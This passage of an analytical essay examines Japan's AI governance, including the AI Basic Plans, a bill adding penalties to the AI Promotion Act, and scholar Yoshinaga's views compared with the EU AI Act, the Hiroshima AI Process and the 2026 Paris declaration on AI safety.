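Four days later, the Cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, meeting the year-end date Yoshinaga had expected. In the plan, the government aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and promised to combine innovation with responses to risk.

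The second plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, reopened the question of binding law. Two months earlier, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had called for "responsible" agile governance, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*, and the plan uses the same phrase. The government commits in the plan to use Article 16 more quickly and to review the legal framework continually, including the Act itself. According to the draft, agents have made the risks more complex and more serious, because agents could set off chains of failures, make it unclear who is responsible, or find and exploit software flaws on their own.

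The draft also proposes building control functions into the design of AI models and greatly strengthening the AI Safety Institute, the government's body for evaluating AI. This is close to what Yoshinaga means by controllability, although the draft doesn't mention her work.

The government has moved more slowly on the two uses of AI that Yoshinaga wanted regulated regardless of what companies did, which are government use and defence. About 180,000 government employees can use its generative AI system, Gennai, and in its draft plan the government promises rules for the AI agents that ministries adopt. So far, though, procurement guidelines cover much of what she thought would need regulation. For defence, the draft calls for making the most of data and AI, but its only governance commitment is that Japan will take part in international discussions of military AI, balancing humanitarian concerns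 against security. If Yoshinaga meant binding law when she called for regulation in 2024, neither the procurement guidelines nor the international discussions meet her condition.

Besides the safety duties for providers of high-performance AI, the working group's outline of 18 November for amending the Act would make those providers report serious harm, according to 日本時事新聞, and would let the government demand information, make recommendations and issue orders. The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a provider could be punished for refusing to report or defying the government, but not simply for neglecting safety. The bill of 27 November apparently targets companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, and still has to go to the Diet.

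The working group justified this by pointing to growing concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected behaviour by AI, and to companies that had refused to cooperate with government inquiries. It did not argue that Japanese businesses had abandoned the guidelines. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a report by the news agency Kyodo, likewise describes the bill as a response to threats such as AI going out of control. So Japan is moving towards binding law before Yoshinaga's 2024 condition about companies has clearly been met. The Diet committees' test and the broader warning in her 2025 commentary fit the decision better. Both her texts predate the proposal, so they don't show whether she supports it.

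The outline keeps much of Yoshinaga's hybrid approach, since the working group rejects a single law for all AI risks. But she would apply binding law by sector, whereas the new duties would depend on what a model can do and whether enough people in Japan use it. A provider could be subject to these duties without working in finance, transport or any other regulated sector.

The government is also looking to loosen rules. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes a separate council that is looking for regulations that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles. The council aims to make recommendations around May 2027.

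The effect of the new penalties may still depend on companies' concern for their reputations. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum fine for disobeying an order at 100 million yen, about $628,000, alongside inspections and up to a year in prison for individuals. That fine would be trivial for Google, whose managers should worry more about inspections, prosecution, or being publicly in breach of a government order.

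The binding duties might not apply to the care-scheduling company. The working group wants to consider exempting specialised, low-risk services, and it is wary of putting the same duties on companies that merely build on a model whose provider already has to make it safe. If the company's agent ran on such a model, the government could demand answers from the model's provider, but it might still have to ask the scheduling company to share its own logs voluntarily.

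## Yoshinaga on the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's planned duties for the most capable models bring it closer to the EU AI Act, a binding 2024 regulation. Yoshinaga discusses the Act at length in her Mita-hyoron article, mostly to contrast it with Japan's approach, though she sees one point in it to learn from. She also thinks the two approaches differ less than they seem. She believes countries should gradually align their rules through shared principles, such as those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023.

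### Her account of the EU AI Act

Yoshinaga calls the Act the world's first comprehensive and direct regulation of AI. The EU wanted to deal with the risks, but it also wanted one set of rules for its 27 member states, so that companies could sell AI across the whole market with legal certainty. The duties depend on the type of AI:

- **Prohibited practices** include "social scoring" that leads to unfair treatment, predicting crime from profiling alone, and recognising emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons.
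- **High-risk systems** could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of the Act's provisions are about them. Providers must manage the risks, disclose information and complete a conformity assessment before sale.
- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots and tools that make deepfakes. Businesses must tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- **General-purpose AI models** have a chapter of their own.

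The Act imposes no specific duties on other AI, such as spam filters. Yoshinaga notes that most AI on the EU market in 2024 was of this kind. The Act does not cover military or research uses.

These rules apply to a Japanese company, even one without a European office, if it offers its service in the EU or if people there use the output of its high-risk system. Yoshinaga therefore expects a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules shape what companies do elsewhere, as happened with the EU's data protection regulation. Japan has amended its own data protection law to align closely with that regulation.

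Yoshinaga singles out the chapter on general-purpose AI models as a useful reference for Japan. The EU had planned to classify AI by its intended purpose, but scientists warned that this would leave a loophole for models without a single purpose. The chapter requires providers to document their models, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

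Japan's sector laws have the same loophole, and the Cabinet Office working group's plan to base duties on a model's abilities would address it in a similar way. But Yoshinaga points out that the EU chapter excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Copying that chapter would therefore not give Japan rules for development and testing, a gap that a member of the working group had identified.

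Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this chapter of the Act. It can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $100 billion in revenue could be fined up to $3 billion, compared with a reported maximum of about $628,000 under Japan's bill.

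The Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery to August 2028.

### Why she would not copy the whole Act

Yoshinaga fears that a sudden comprehensive law would make cautious Japanese companies give up developing AI. Her description of the EU AI Act weakens this argument, because a law can cover all AI and still impose no duties on most of it. A company that makes spam filters would have little to fear from a Japanese version of the Act.

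Her worry is more convincing for products near the boundary of the high-risk category. A company might have to pay lawyers to find out whether its product was high-risk, and a very cautious one might drop the product instead. The EU's postponement of the August 2026 date also gives some support to her preference for going slowly, since some companies had already prepared for it.

Yoshinaga doesn't think Japan's approach would suit every country. She writes that Japan can rely on guidelines for AI partly because it has a solid data protection law, whereas the United States has no comprehensive federal one. She groups Japan with Britain, Israel and Singapore, which also relied mainly on voluntary measures and existing law when she wrote. China already had binding rules for particular types of AI, such as recommender systems and generative AI, and South Korea was considering a comprehensive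 law, which it has since passed.

Yoshinaga has a reason beyond politeness for not criticising other countries. If guidelines depend on strong existing laws and on companies that take official guidance seriously, a country with neither should be slow to copy Japan. In her 2025 commentary, she presents Japan's experience as a model for other nations, but by her own reasoning it suits only some of them.

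### A hiring tool sold in Japan and the EU

Yoshinaga wrote in 2024 that there is "actually not much difference" between hard and soft law. As evidence, she says that every country advocates human-centric AI, safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing common technical standards. She also finds at international conferences that the two kinds of law are becoming similar.

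The principles have certainly converged, partly because governments read one another's documents. In her later commentary, Yoshinaga lists the EU AI Act among the foreign texts that the AI Guidelines for Business draw on or refer to. But agreement on principles doesn't show that companies face similar consequences. Suppose a Tokyo company sells software that ranks job applicants to one employer in Osaka and another in Lyon. The EU AI Act classes such software as high-risk, so once the high-risk duties apply, the two markets compare as follows:

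| | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | The guidelines ask the company to look for unfair bias and the employer to tell applicants about the AI and keep a human in charge of the decision. Each business decides how. | The company must manage risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and design the tool for human oversight. The employer must oversee it and tell applicants about it. |
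| Checks before sale | No AI rule requires one for a private sale. | The company must complete a conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database. |
| Enforcement | The government can investigate and give guidance, but it can't use the AI Promotion Act to fine the company or order it to withdraw the tool. | National authorities can demand records, order the company to correct or withdraw the tool, and impose fines. |
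| Remedies | An applicant can ask for an explanation, as the guidelines recommend, or sue under general law. | An applicant can complain to an authority, has a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a significant decision, and can sue under other laws. |

The EU and Japan differ less in their checks before sale than they seem to. For hiring tools, the EU lets the company carry out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside inspector has to approve the software before the employer in Lyon buys it. A Japanese company that conscientiously follows Japan's guidelines might run many of the same tests. But the European company must also produce records that an authority can request later, and it breaks the law if they are missing.

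That matters if the tool turns out to rank women below equally qualified men. A French authority could make the company fix the tool or take it off the market, even if no applicant had gone to court. Japan's equal opportunity law forbids sex discrimination in recruitment, but it applies to employers, so the company that made the tool could go on selling it. Customers might stop using it, but only if somebody discovered the bias.

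The two applicants' legal positions are more similar when it comes to compensation. The EU AI Act doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to damages, so the woman in Lyon would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, much as the woman in Osaka would rely on general law. The right to an explanation would still help the woman in Lyon find out whether she had a case.

Yoshinaga is right that a careful company would do much the same work in both markets, but a careless one would face very different consequences. Her claim is also hard to reconcile with her warning that comprehensive regulation would frighten companies away from AI. If companies fear the penalties, the difference between hard and soft law matters to them and to the people the rules protect.

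The Tokyo company may decide it is cheaper to build one product to the EU's standard and sell it everywhere. In that case the applicant in Osaka benefits from European law without rights under it. A Japanese company that sells only at home has no such reason to do the extra work.

### How the Hiroshima AI Process works

G7 leaders agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers met in September, and in October governments discussed the work with others at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. On 30 October the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December it adopted these as part of a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which Yoshinaga describes as the first international framework to combine principles with a code of conduct.

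The code has eleven points. Among other things, developers should test for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, protect their systems from theft and attack, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and governments can carry out its aims through guidelines or binding law.

Japan also wanted countries outside the G7 to take part. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had 53 member countries and regions by June. That early number is impressive, but joining commits a government to very little, and membership had grown to only 58 by October 2025.

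The reporting framework is a better test because participating organisations have to describe what they do. The OECD launched it in February 2025 and publishes their answers to a questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

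This is a good result for a voluntary scheme, since some of the most important developers answered. Anyone can now compare their answers, which was not possible when the code was only a list of recommendations. But the organisations describe their own practices, and a developer that doesn't answer faces no penalty. Twenty organisations are also few compared with the many companies that build AI systems in the Friends Group's 58 countries and regions. The framework has made leading developers more open about their work, but it can't show whether the code changed what they do.

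### Her case for gradual convergence

Yoshinaga thinks binding global rules are unlikely because countries differ in their legal traditions, institutional capacity and level of technology. She therefore supports "incremental convergence", in which countries agree on principles, learn from one another and slowly align their approaches, while each decides how to apply the principles.

One binding international treaty on AI already exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which Japan signed in February 2025. Although it is binding, it fits Yoshinaga's argument. Its terms are broad, and each country can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to deal with them by other means. Governments could agree on a binding text partly because it left so much open.

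The practical aim of convergence is interoperability, meaning that complying with one country's rules helps a developer comply with another's. For example, a developer that tests a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks could ideally use the same results to answer the OECD's questionnaire, satisfy the European Commission and meet Japan's planned safety duties. For that, the authorities would have to accept the same kinds of tests, and they can share a belief in safety without agreeing on which tests to accept. Yoshinaga sees a role here for the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States, Japan and others have set up, which study evaluation methods and cooperate with one another.

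Hiroki Habuka puts more emphasis on this kind of detail. In a 2024 CSIS report on the next steps for the Hiroshima AI Process, he and David Socol de la Osa argue that the G7 should develop the code further to make national frameworks interoperable, including through common terms and approaches to risk. Habuka had said in May 2023 that an international standard would be challenging because values differ even within the G7, according to the Bloomberg article *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up 'Hiroshima Process' to Govern AI*. He also thought governments should ultimately use hard law if there was a major problem.

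In the same article, Yoshinaga said it would be important to involve as many countries as possible, including lower-income ones. She gives reasons in her 2024 article, writing that countries in the Global South are especially worried about losing jobs to AI and about whether they will have access to it at all. A code written by the G7 for developers of advanced systems does little to address either concern.

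The two proposals are in tension, since it is harder to agree on precise tests with 58 governments than with seven. The large group could sensibly discuss aims while a smaller one works out technical methods, provided that countries outside the smaller group could still object to the results. The G7 may be moving this way. Its digital ministers discussed the safety of frontier AI on 20 October 2026, and 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that one option is a high-level group of specialists.

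The G7's leaders have also supported interoperability on one subject, child safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that their child-protection commitments at the 2026 summit included a move from isolated national regulations towards an interoperable framework "among advanced economies". France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to the summit's discussions, but a child-safety framework for advanced economies is much narrower than the convergence Yoshinaga has in mind.

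Yoshinaga warned in 2024 that countries ahead in AI technology will ultimately control the rules and force them on countries without a competitive advantage. This helps explain why she cares so much about innovation in Japan. But the EU is a counterexample from her own article. Its rules affect Japanese companies because they want to sell to its large market, even though the leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese. Japan also has a large market, so it could gain influence through its own rules as well as through better technology.

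### Did Japan refuse to sign the Paris declaration?

On 9 November 2026 France hosted a meeting that produced a declaration on the safety and security of advanced AI. Governments and companies committed to independent testing, faster warnings about serious incidents and a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models. The declaration names the Hiroshima process among the efforts that laid the groundwork.

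Some reports suggested that Japan had stayed out. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026), an article on a German news site about Japan, reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for better AI regulation but had not signed the final document. This would fit poorly with Yoshinaga's account, which credits Takaichi with proposing the 2016 principles and Japan with leading the international discussion.

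The official lists conflict. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), last changed on the evening of the meeting, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, gives the same six. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

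Japan most likely joined after the first list came out, since the Canadian version was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch list could also contain a mistake, because it leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian list includes. Either way, there is no good evidence that Takaichi refused, and her government may have just needed more time.

Takaichi's other actions don't suggest hostility to international agreements. According to the Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she told the meeting that international cooperation was essential because cyberattacks and loss of control could affect people across borders, and that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. According to the Prime Minister's Office, she had told her government in July to arrange one and had promised to review the AI Promotion Act so that the government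 could evaluate high-performance AI. Japan also signed the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, as did China, India and Kenya, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's list of signatories.

The other absences are a greater problem for gradual convergence. Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in November. Even the longer Dutch list includes only four of the G7's seven countries. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

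Google had been willing to answer the OECD's questionnaire about its practices. Describing what a company already does is easier than promising outside evaluation and a means of shutdown, so those who agree to the first stage may not agree to the second. Yoshinaga's gradual method can still bring willing countries and companies closer together, but it can bring in a leading developer that stays outside only through the laws of the countries where that developer wants to sell.
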